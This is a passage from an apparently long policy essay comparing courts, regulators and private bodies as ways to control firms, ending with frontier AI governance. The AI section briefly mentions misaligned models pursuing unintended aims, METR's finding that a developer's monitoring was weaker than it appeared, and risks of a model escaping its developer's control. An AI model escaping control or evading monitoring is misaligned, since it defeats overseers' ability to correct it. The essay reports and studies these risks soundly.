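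When subversion is expensive, strict liability is best, because a uniform rule would make plants that gain nothing from the system spend $0.6 million a year on it. A negligence rule can also spare these plants that expense, but only if they have a lower accident risk to begin with and the penalty isn't so large that their owners install the system anyway.

At middling levels of X, regulation may be the only option that works. Each useful installation produces a net gain of $0.4 million, so the rule is better than doing nothing if the system is useless at fewer than 40% of plants. When subversion is very cheap, Glaeser and Shleifer recommend having no rule, since a rule would lead to bribes without improving safety. Their example is the anti-monopoly commission that Russia set up in 1992. It was too weak to confront large enterprises, so it compiled lists of small firms that might abuse local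 market power, such as bakeries. The owners often had to pay bribes to get off the lists.

The model's ranking depends on when the firm pays to subvert enforcement. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the firm builds up its power to resist before any accident, but their thresholds compare X with the penalty, which makes sense only if the firm pays after it gets into trouble. If the chemical company instead had to pay lobbyists and lawyers every year to be sure of escaping the penalty, its owner would compare that bill with the $0.6 million cost of the safety system under both regulation and negligence. Regulation would then no longer be harder to subvert than negligence. It would still be harder to subvert than strict liability, under which a careful owner expects to pay another $1 million a year for the accidents that still happen. The original ranking therefore suits bribes and delaying tactics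 after an accident better than it suits permanent lobbying.

### The American Progressive Era

Glaeser and Shleifer built the model to explain why the United States, which had left most control of business to the courts, created so many regulators between 1887 and 1917. They argue that firms grew much faster than the cost of subverting a court. If the chemical company were ten times as large, with ten times the harm and precaution costs, the necessary penalties would rise to $12 million for regulation, $300 million for negligence and $600 million for strict liability. A company that could escape for $110 million would now defeat both kinds of liability but not the regulator.

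American firms grew enormously. A large but incomplete survey in 1832 found 106 manufacturers with assets above $100,000, and by 1917 there were 278 firms with more than $20 million. There is also plenty of evidence that courts served the powerful. Albert Cardozo, a New York judge who owed his post to the city's political machine, freed several hundred criminals who were or might be useful to the machine. Families of workers killed in industrial accidents received eight months' pay on average, and about 40% received nothing. These low payments do not prove that the courts were subverted, because the law barred a claim if the worker or a colleague had been careless, and Glaeser and Shleifer can attribute that rule only partly to pressure from manufacturers.

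The history gives weaker support to the claim that regulators were harder to subvert, because industry's attitude to regulation evidently varied from law to law. Glaeser and Shleifer write that industry fiercely opposed the new regulation, but Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, reports that railway companies supported the 1887 act creating the Interstate Commerce Commission because a ban on selective discounts would protect their cartels. He also notes that other groups supported the act and that later amendments seem to have favoured the railways less.

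Another difficulty is that firms became large years or even decades before most of the reforms. Glaeser and Shleifer attribute the delay to the growing number of voters whom big business had harmed, the spread of magazines that exposed corruption, and the rise of Theodore Roosevelt. These explanations are reasonable, but they are about politics, not efficiency. Glaeser and Shleifer also suggest that deregulation from the 1970s onwards happened because courts had become harder to subvert. But nobody has measured X in either period, so the model can explain a move towards regulation or away from it.

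*Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a critique of this work, objects that courts and regulators can both be subverted and that neither is better in every case. The model allows for this, and the journal version of the article (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2003) also includes a combination of litigation and regulation among the options.

### Capture

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a firm bends a law that was supposed to control it, but the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want the law in the first place. According to the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, Stigler was challenging the "idealistic view" that regulation serves the public. Stigler argued that politicians supply regulation and industries demand it. A government can bar newcomers from a market, which existing firms cannot lawfully do themselves, and those firms will give politicians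 votes and money in return. The public loses because each customer has too little at stake to resist, a problem Komesar calls minoritarian bias.

Posner's examples include the telephone company AT&T, which pressed for state regulation to end competition, and truckers and airlines, which supported regulation of their own industries because they considered competition "excessive". Joskow and Noll (1981), in *Regulation in Theory and Practice*, reviewed studies of what such rules cost. Some researchers compared interstate airlines, whose fares a federal board controlled, with airlines flying unregulated routes inside California. They and others found losses that were large relative to the size of the markets. Later work on freight accounted for differences in service quality and reduced one set of estimates to about a tenth of their original size. Even so, Joskow and Noll reported that economists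 almost unanimously favored removing price and entry controls in several competitive industries.

That evidence does not easily apply to safety rules, which Joskow and Noll treat as a separate category. A company gains from a rule that keeps out its competitors, but often loses from one that makes it install a filter. Some historians, however, think large American firms welcomed factory safety rules because small rivals could not afford to comply. Losses also do not prove capture, since an honest agency that misunderstands a market can cause them too.

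Posner found Stigler's version promising but rejected the simpler idea that industries gradually take over the agencies that regulate them. That idea cannot predict which industry an agency will favour when it regulates rivals, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did with railways, truckers and barge lines. It also leaves out agencies that favour an industry's customers. Posner also doubted that officials who hope for industry jobs must be lax, because they can improve their prospects by showing they are good at their work.

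In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue for a stricter standard of proof, under which anyone alleging capture should show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry caused the shift. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which only reduces the regulation's benefit. Suppose lobbying weakens a rule that costs $3 million, so that it prevents $4 million of harm instead of $10 million. The industry has won most of what it wanted, but the rule is still worth keeping because it prevents more harm than it costs.

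Steven Croley's *Regulation and Public Interests* (2008) describes cases in which agencies acted against powerful industries, including a federal attempt to regulate tobacco. These cases show that capture is not inevitable, but they can't establish how common it is, because Croley chose them to explain how regulation can succeed.

### Independent agencies after June 2026

Congress tried to make some agencies harder to influence by protecting their leaders from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This made influence with the president less useful to a company that wanted the FTC to drop a case, and made it harder for the president to turn the agency against his opponents. But independence also gives voters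 less control over commissioners who misuse their power or side with an industry.

The Supreme Court had upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving any of the reasons the law required. On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who can answer to the public for his officials only if he can remove them. It also doubted that independence works as its supporters hope, because officials who are free of the president often become more subservient to Congress.

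The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026), the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal by five votes to four, citing the founders' belief that monetary policy should be free of political interference. The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

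For the agencies it affects, the ruling could reverse the order in which institutions fail. Glaeser and Shleifer's thresholds assume that subverting a judge and subverting a regulator cost the same. Suppose a company with access to the president can now stop a commission for $1 million, while stopping a federal judge, who serves for life, still costs $45 million. In the chemical plant example, regulation would fail and negligence liability would work. The ruling could also strengthen regulation, because a president who wants strict enforcement can now dismiss commissioners who favour an industry. Either way, enforcement will depend more on who is president, and a company that expects a friendlier one in two years has a stronger reason to delay.

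Many agencies also need the courts to enforce their orders. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points out that the 2024 *Jarkesy* decision moved some civil penalty cases from agencies to federal courts with juries. In those cases, a company can escape a penalty by stopping either the commission or the court. Glaeser and Shleifer think judges are harder to subvert when a powerful regulator brings the case than when an individual victim does, but this helps only if the commission is willing to bring it. Caputo accepts that the recent rulings make it clearer who is responsible for a decision, but he thinks they do so by making government less capable.

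Congress could respond by requiring a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or a majority large enough to need votes from both parties. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. These rules are better at preventing an abusive order than at securing enforcement against a company that would prefer no order. The ruling changes little for agencies the president already controlled, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, and it does not apply to state regulators.

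### When the firms are few, rich and well informed

At first sight, the model strongly supports regulating frontier developers. To make a developer take the precaution that costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, strict liability would need a penalty of $500 billion and negligence one of $250 billion. A regulator who catches half of all violations would need a fine of only $1 billion. If a developer could defeat any penalty by spending $20 billion, only regulation would work.

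That result depends on the regulator's ability to spot a violation. If the developer knows so much more that the regulator catches only one violation in 100, the necessary fine rises to $50 billion and regulation fails as well. Glaeser and Shleifer assume that regulators can use simple rules, such as a requirement for safety equipment, which inspectors, workers or customers can check easily. Judging whether a developer has tested a model properly is much harder than seeing whether a factory has a filter, and the rules that outsiders can check most easily may not be the ones that prevent disasters. A government could use private auditors, but they may be lenient with the companies that pay them.

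If X, the cost of subverting the law, stays the same as firms grow, a large enough firm will defeat the regulator too, however good its inspectors are. Deterring the chemical company at 100 times its original size would take a $120 million fine, more than the $110 million it would cost the company to escape. Glaeser and Shleifer point out that subverting the law costs a firm less per unit of output as it grows, which gives it another reason to expand. Woodrow Wilson wanted to break up monopolies instead of regulating them, while other reformers wanted a professional civil service, whose officials would be harder to buy.

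A few firms can organise easily against a rule they all dislike, but they may also block each other. When Cornelius Vanderbilt and Jay Gould fought over the Erie railway, both bought judges and legislators, and their bidding raised the price of a favourable law. Glaeser and Shleifer note that in Russia in the 1990s, rival tycoons who could all afford bribes sometimes had to appeal to the law as well as pay to win. Rivalry between developers might similarly help a regulator when a rule favours one of them, though not when it burdens them all equally.

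These examples also show why X is not fixed. Glaeser and Shleifer acknowledge that laws can make subversion harder, and several of the Progressive reforms aimed to do this. *The Injustice of Inequality* (Glaeser, Scheinkman and Shleifer, 2003) models how inequality of wealth and political power affects how much courts are subverted. An institution that resists pressure today may not once the companies it oversees become much richer.

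A legislature also has to choose without knowing X. Suppose the safety system is useless at 30% of chemical plants. Leaving aside the cost of inspectors and trials, regulation produces an average gain of $0.1 million a year per plant. Strict liability produces $0.28 million if subversion is too expensive. But if owners can escape liability for $20 million, they leave the system out and spend that sum after each accident, which at a 2% yearly risk wastes an average of $0.4 million a year per plant. The legislature would need to be about 74% sure that the courts could resist subversion for strict liability to be the better choice. If the $20 million were a bribe, and the legislature counted it as a transfer rather than waste, it would need to be only about 36% sure.

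## When private and voluntary bodies can govern

Regulators often understand a technology less well than the firms that make it, and courts act only after someone sues. Private bodies can make up for some of these weaknesses, because they can pay industry salaries and rewrite a rule in weeks. But they tend to depend on money, staff or consent from the firms they check. How well they govern depends on what stops them from going easy on those firms.

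### Who pays, and what happens to firms that stay out

The chemical plants in the earlier examples could regulate themselves through a trade association, follow a published standard, hire an auditor, or buy insurance from a company that inspects its clients. Each of these options would be voluntary, whereas in a regulatory market the law would require the plants to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

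| | Who pays | What a firm risks by breaking the rules | Firms that stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry association | Members, through dues | Expulsion | Owe nothing, and may still share in the industry's better reputation |
| Standards body | Buyers of the standard, and companies that lend it experts | Loss of a certificate, if anyone checks | Can ignore the standard unless a law or a customer insists on it |
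| Paid auditor | The audited firm | A bad report | Go unaudited |
| Insurer | The insured firm | A higher premium or cancelled cover | Bear their own losses, up to their assets |
| Regulatory market | The regulated firm | Fines, or loss of good standing with the government | Face government penalties |

A neighbour injured by an explosion can sue the plant under any of these arrangements, unless the law takes that right away. Suing the association or the auditor is usually much harder, because she had no contract with them. The agencies that rated risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis even had special protection from liability for their mistakes, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, point out in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026).

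Governments have so far left much of the technical detail of AI safety to standards bodies, and Hadfield and Clark doubt that this will work. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a business to set objectives such as fairness and to document how it pursues them, but the business decides what is fair enough. Most of the experts who draft such standards work for companies that will use them, and outsiders have to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on 14 standards. They accept that engineers can write the rules when everyone wants the same outcome, as with the boiler standards that the private Franklin Institute produced in 1836 after explosions on riverboats. But how much risk to accept in return for a more useful model is a political choice, and they want an accountable government to make it.

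Private rules also work better when nobody gains by breaking them. American railways agreed on time zones through an association called the General Time Convention, one of the successes that Hadfield and Freedman describe in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. A railway that ignored the agreement would have confused its own passengers. By contrast, a chemical plant that leaves out a safety system saves $0.6 million a year, while its neighbours bear much of the added risk.

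### Ostrom's conditions

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that kept to their rules even though individuals could gain by breaking them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures, some of which their users had managed for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 limited villagers to sending as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced it could fine offenders and keep half the money. Ostrom found eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share.

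| Condition | Does it hold among frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows who belongs to the group | Mostly. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, but others can copy their methods or build on published models. |
| The rules suit local circumstances | Doubtful. Tests go out of date as models change. |
| People affected by the rules can help to change them | Developers can. The strangers a model might harm cannot. |
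| Monitors belong to the group or answer to it | Partly. Outside reviewers see what a company agrees to show them. |
| Penalties start small and rise with repeated offences | No. Developers have no shared body that fines or expels them. |
| Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | No. |
| The government lets the group make its own rules | Partly. Competition law limits what rivals may agree on. |
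| Larger systems have several layers of organisation | Barely. States and national governments act with little coordination. |

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers who share safety information directly risk breaking competition law, so they may need a government or private intermediary. Developers could supply some of the other missing conditions themselves, for example by creating a body that can fine its members.

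Frontier developers would find it harder to reproduce the incentives of Törbel's villagers, whose own cows would go hungry if they ruined the pasture. A developer would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and developers as a group could cooperate well by their own standards while imposing risks on everyone else. Ostrom's conditions help to explain when a group can restrain its members for the group's benefit, but are much less useful for explaining when it will restrain them for the benefit of outsiders.

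### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and the main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its principles and work towards codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. They reported their own progress, and in the programme's early years the association neither required outside checks nor expelled anyone for falling short.

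Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used official records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 at 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members to begin with, and they improved more slowly after the programme started.

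Firms chose whether to join, so the comparison does not prove that membership made any firm's performance worse. Perhaps firms whose pollution was very hard to reduce joined because they most needed a better image. That explanation would reflect just as badly on the programme, since it implies that the programme attracted poor performers and then did little to change them.

Accidents may be different, since a 2013 study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about three a year per 100 plants. An explosion can destroy the company's own equipment and kill its workers, whereas routine emissions drift away from the plant. If both findings are right, the programme helped firms to do things that were already partly in their interest.

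### The nuclear operators' institute

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 frightened the other American utilities with nuclear plants, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Within the year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees tells its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

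INPO sent teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant and gave it a grade. It kept the grades from the public but revealed them to the utilities' chief executives at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run utility was embarrassed in front of his peers. The utilities' mutual insurer also made INPO membership a condition of coverage. Emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

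These figures have no comparison group, because every utility belonged to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Rees's evidence on how INPO and the NRC worked together is more useful. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the owner's board to replace the management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

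INPO understood the management's failings at Peach Bottom earlier and in more depth than the NRC did, but it needed the NRC's power to close the plant. This is a case of institutional complementarity, in which one institution performs better because another is present. One drawback of keeping the grades secret was that people living near the plant did not know what the industry knew.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

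The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size and kept the existing system for one. For the other, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a sample of the measurements without warning, and in the second year these auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

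Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% did, according to independent measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

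The factories also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones accounted for most of the reduction. This is the best evidence of the three because chance decided which factories were in which group. It cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, since the researchers introduced them together. It also does not show that better audits would work without a regulator, because the state's power to close the factories gave them a reason to respond.

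Together with the other two cases, the experiment suggests three questions to ask about a private body: whether it can find out what a firm is doing without relying on the firm's word, whether the firm can replace it with a more lenient one, and whether a firm that ignores it faces serious consequences. The new system in Gujarat did well on all three. INPO did too, with the NRC's help, and Responsible Care did badly. Three cases cannot prove a general rule, but these fit what the earlier models of enforcement would predict.

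### Regulatory markets for AI

Hadfield and Clark first proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019. Their 2026 version works through the example of preventing people from using frontier models to make biological weapons:

1. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. Red teams attack a model on purpose to find ways of making it do harm.
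2. The government states the outcome it wants, such as high confidence that the model gives terrorists no significant help in making listed toxins.
3. A group of experts judges which applicants have methods good enough to achieve this, and licenses several of them.
4. Each developer chooses one, pays it and meets its requirements. It can later switch to another.
5. The experts keep testing the licensed companies and can suspend or revoke a licence.

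The red-teaming companies would compete on cost and convenience, because the government would require all of them to achieve the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark hope that profit would attract investors and engineers to AI testing, because they think governments are poor at inventing the technology for it. They report a partial counterexample from China, where a state standards committee quickly wrote numerical tests for chatbots. A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how the tests affect the quality and cost of the systems.

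The obvious danger is a race to the most lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator could raise its yearly profit by a proportion g by going easy on clients, which would also add r to its yearly chance of losing its licence for good. If it discounts future profits at a rate ρ, being strict is worth π/ρ, where π is its yearly profit. Being lenient is worth π(1 + g)/(ρ + r). Leniency therefore pays if

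r < g × ρ.

A private regulator with ten clients that could win two more by being lenient has g = 20%. At a discount rate of 5%, a 1% yearly chance of losing its licence is enough to keep it strict. A regulator with two clients that could win a third by being lenient has g = 50%, so the yearly chance must be at least 2.5%. If its investors demand a 25% annual return, the chance must be at least 12.5%. A government that notices leniency only after a disaster, when the chance of a disaster is perhaps 0.2% a year, would not deter leniency in any of these cases.

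Hadfield (2026) replies in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a private regulator's market share falls to zero if it loses its licence, and that rivals have a reason to report cheating. She adds that public regulators depend on politicians for their budgets and may hope for jobs in industry. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely in a regulatory market than under public regulation, and may be less likely. The formula supports her if the government checks results well. But a rival could respond to a lenient competitor by becoming lenient too, especially if the government is slow to act on complaints.

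Hadfield and Clark accept that governments have failed before to supervise private bodies doing regulatory work. The US aviation regulator let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed. They also admit that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies make a given type of AI. They argue that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. That argument works for facial recognition or AI in hiring, but with perhaps ten frontier developers, the government would have about as many private regulators to watch as developers, and each client would be worth a great deal to its regulator. The global market they also propose would add few clients because there are few frontier developers anywhere.

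The closest precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. Hadfield notes that FINRA has a monopoly, and that some critics think it has become too much like a government agency. FINRA shows that a government can delegate regulation to a private body and supervise it, but it provides little evidence about what happens when regulated firms can choose their regulator.

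### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them every year. A certified developer could not be sued under tort law for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier withdrew the certificate. It would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, such as when a system escaped during testing, and for breaches of consumer or civil rights laws.

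Ball compares AI with electricity and the telephone, whose providers are not usually liable when criminals use them. He thinks that if people could sue over misuse, juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrived. He also cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid in American tort cases, compared with 85% under a federal programme for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine programme gives victims another source of compensation in place of lawsuits, and his proposal does not.

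To prevent a race to the bottom, Ball would punish a lax certifier's clients as well as the certifier. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence, every developer it had certified would lose protection from lawsuits at once, so a careful developer would avoid a certifier known for leniency. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, meant for serious misconduct. With only two or three certifiers, revoking one licence could expose half the industry to lawsuits, so the commission might hesitate to do it.

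Certifiers would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people have worked for developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests making them sell the shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. Each of these rules makes it harder to recruit experts, whose knowledge is the main argument for private certifiers. Limiting the proportion with industry experience also does nothing about staff who hope to join a developer later.

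Victims would lose the most. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to steal $10 million and disappears. If the developer was careless but not grossly so, the victims could recover nothing from it, even if they could prove it was careless. Ball offers two weaker versions. One would remove the developer's protection above a threshold such as $500 million of damage, and the other would replace it with a presumption of reasonable care that victims could try to rebut. Both would preserve some of liability's incentive for developers to take precautions their auditors cannot see. The full version removes most of that incentive, at least for misuse, so the certifier has to set the right standard.

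Ball describes the choice between certification and ordinary liability as a kind of market test. But developers would choose whichever was cheaper for them, and the people a model might harm would have no say. If many developers opted in, that would show that certification cost them less than lawsuits, but not that it prevented more harm.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that businesses are already wary of AI and will reward developers who reduce the uncertainty. They describe four ways this can happen. Insurers can charge less for safer systems, auditors can verify developers' claims, large customers can set conditions for buying, and investors can examine a company's risks before investing. All four need information that outsiders can compare, so the paper proposes that developers disclose details such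 as test results and safety spending in a standard form.

They express the value of an AI project to a business as

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X),

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how much the return might vary, and λ is how much the business dislikes that variation. Suppose a bank expects a $10 million return from an AI system, with σ = $6 million and λ = 0.5. The system is worth $7 million to it. If an audit of the system reduced σ to $2 million, the system would be worth $9 million, so the bank would pay up to $2 million for the audit.

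A bank would pay nothing extra for an audit of risks to other people. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) counts only private returns unless someone adds harm to others, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

Their case studies point to the same limit. Commercial landlords installed new roofs to get cheaper insurance, but a storm would have damaged their own buildings. BP lost $105 billion in market value after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and investors then demanded more information about its risks. They had reason to care because the cleanup and legal settlements cost the company $65 billion. Without public enforcement and liability, other people would have borne most of the harm from the spill. Hadfield and Freedman similarly argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law settles who is liable.

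Public purchasing is a partial exception, because a government can consider harm to people other than the buyer. The US military spends $916 billion a year and already imposes security standards on its suppliers. It could refuse to buy models from developers that fail a safety test, even without a new law. This would have little effect on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

### What developers do voluntarily

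METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an unusually detailed outside review of a developer's safety claims in October 2026. Anthropic had reported that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

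The review counts in favour of voluntary oversight. Anthropic gave outsiders unpublished evidence, and they published conclusions that it probably did not welcome. Auditors under Gujarat's old system rarely reported such conclusions. METR also depends on its reputation for independence, which gives it a reason to be candid. But a developer can decline the next review or invite someone else, and METR cannot block a model's release. METR has no agency behind it comparable to the NRC, which INPO could rely on to act when a utility ignored it. The review's conclusion will go out of date quickly, because it rests on the models' limited capabilities and the models are improving.

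On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

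By this estimate, about 95% of the six-week delay has no effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be far off, but a large gap between the length of the delay and its effect is plausible, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its announcement binds no other developer. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses the time to make its own model safer, which the estimate does not measure. As a way to slow the whole field, it has the same weakness as one farmer keeping his cows off a shared pasture, since the others can carry on.

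Hadfield and Freedman warn that voluntary measures can also reduce political support for binding ones by making it look as though someone is dealing with the problem. They may be right, but a candid review can also increase that support by giving legislators specific reasons to want better evidence, as METR's does.

### The dispute over licensing evaluators

Anthropic has also tried to shape the binding rules. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". An evaluator that found an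 imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026).

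Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that evaluators would not need a licence and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic told critics that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but defended the proposals overall as sensible policies it had advocated since June.

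The missing licence matters because a licence gives an evaluator something to lose. In the earlier formula, if almost anyone can register and the government seldom removes a name, r is close to zero and an evaluator gains by being lenient. The draft differs in this respect from the regulatory market that an Anthropic co-founder had proposed with Hadfield. A bipartisan discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act" is closer to their proposal. According to DLA Piper (2026), it would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers.

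Licensing evaluators would not solve the problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed if developers could still choose any licence holder. Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors had a reason to report good results even without being paid more for them, because they knew that the factory would choose next year's auditor. A ban on contingent fees would leave that incentive in place. The government could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

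By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither bill, but several states had acted. Illinois went furthest, with a law that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that from 2028 large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework. A developer could therefore pass by following a weak framework. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is at most 0.6% of revenue for any developer subject to the audit rule.

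California's version is voluntary. The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers that choose to use one may pay it market rates, again provided that payment does not depend on the result. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early draft would have given certified developers a presumption of reasonable care in court, much like Ball's weaker option. The legislature removed that presumption. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle the case, so victims keep their claims. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI called the two laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

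Other states have been more cautious. Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations in April, and Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot scheme, according to Fathom (2026). Fathom promotes the idea, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, is Hadfield's co-author. In Ohio, legislators have introduced a bill with the presumption of reasonable care that California dropped. None of the state laws takes the choice of auditor away from the developer.

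## How the performance of institutions is measured

Once Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028, researchers can compare them with California's voluntary ones to see which work better, but the result will be hard to interpret because the same companies sell the same models in both states. A developer audited to satisfy Illinois will also have been audited when it sells to Californians. The comparison could therefore show no difference even if compulsory audits do a lot of good.

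### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison measures two arrangements against the same goal. The number of lawsuits says little about an inspectorate whose job is to prevent accidents. The conditions also have to be similar. A court that settles quarrels between neighbours may have a better record than an inspectorate that deals with a whole city's smoke because the court's work is easier. The comparison should cover the full cost of each arrangement, including the public budget, firms' spending on compliance and people's spending on lawyers, as well as the harm that remains.

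The researcher also has to know why each place adopted the arrangement it has. Suppose towns with a smoke inspectorate lose an average of $15,000 a year to smoke, and towns without one lose $10,000. The inspectors look useless. But perhaps those towns hired inspectors because their smoke was unusually bad, and would have lost $25,000 without them. In that case the inspectors prevent $10,000 of damage a year. In general,

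observed difference = effect of the arrangement + difference that would exist anyway,

which here is $5,000 = −$10,000 + $15,000. Researchers observe only the left-hand side.

Ostrom (2010) reports that, in a database of 229 irrigation systems in Nepal, those that farmers ran performed better than those the government ran. The farmers' systems tended to grow more rice, share water more evenly and stay in better repair. Wai Fung Lam had found the same pattern in an earlier analysis that adjusted for environmental differences between the sites. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured. If the government tends to step in where farmers get on badly with each other, its systems would look worse even if it ran them equally well. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding who works under which rules.

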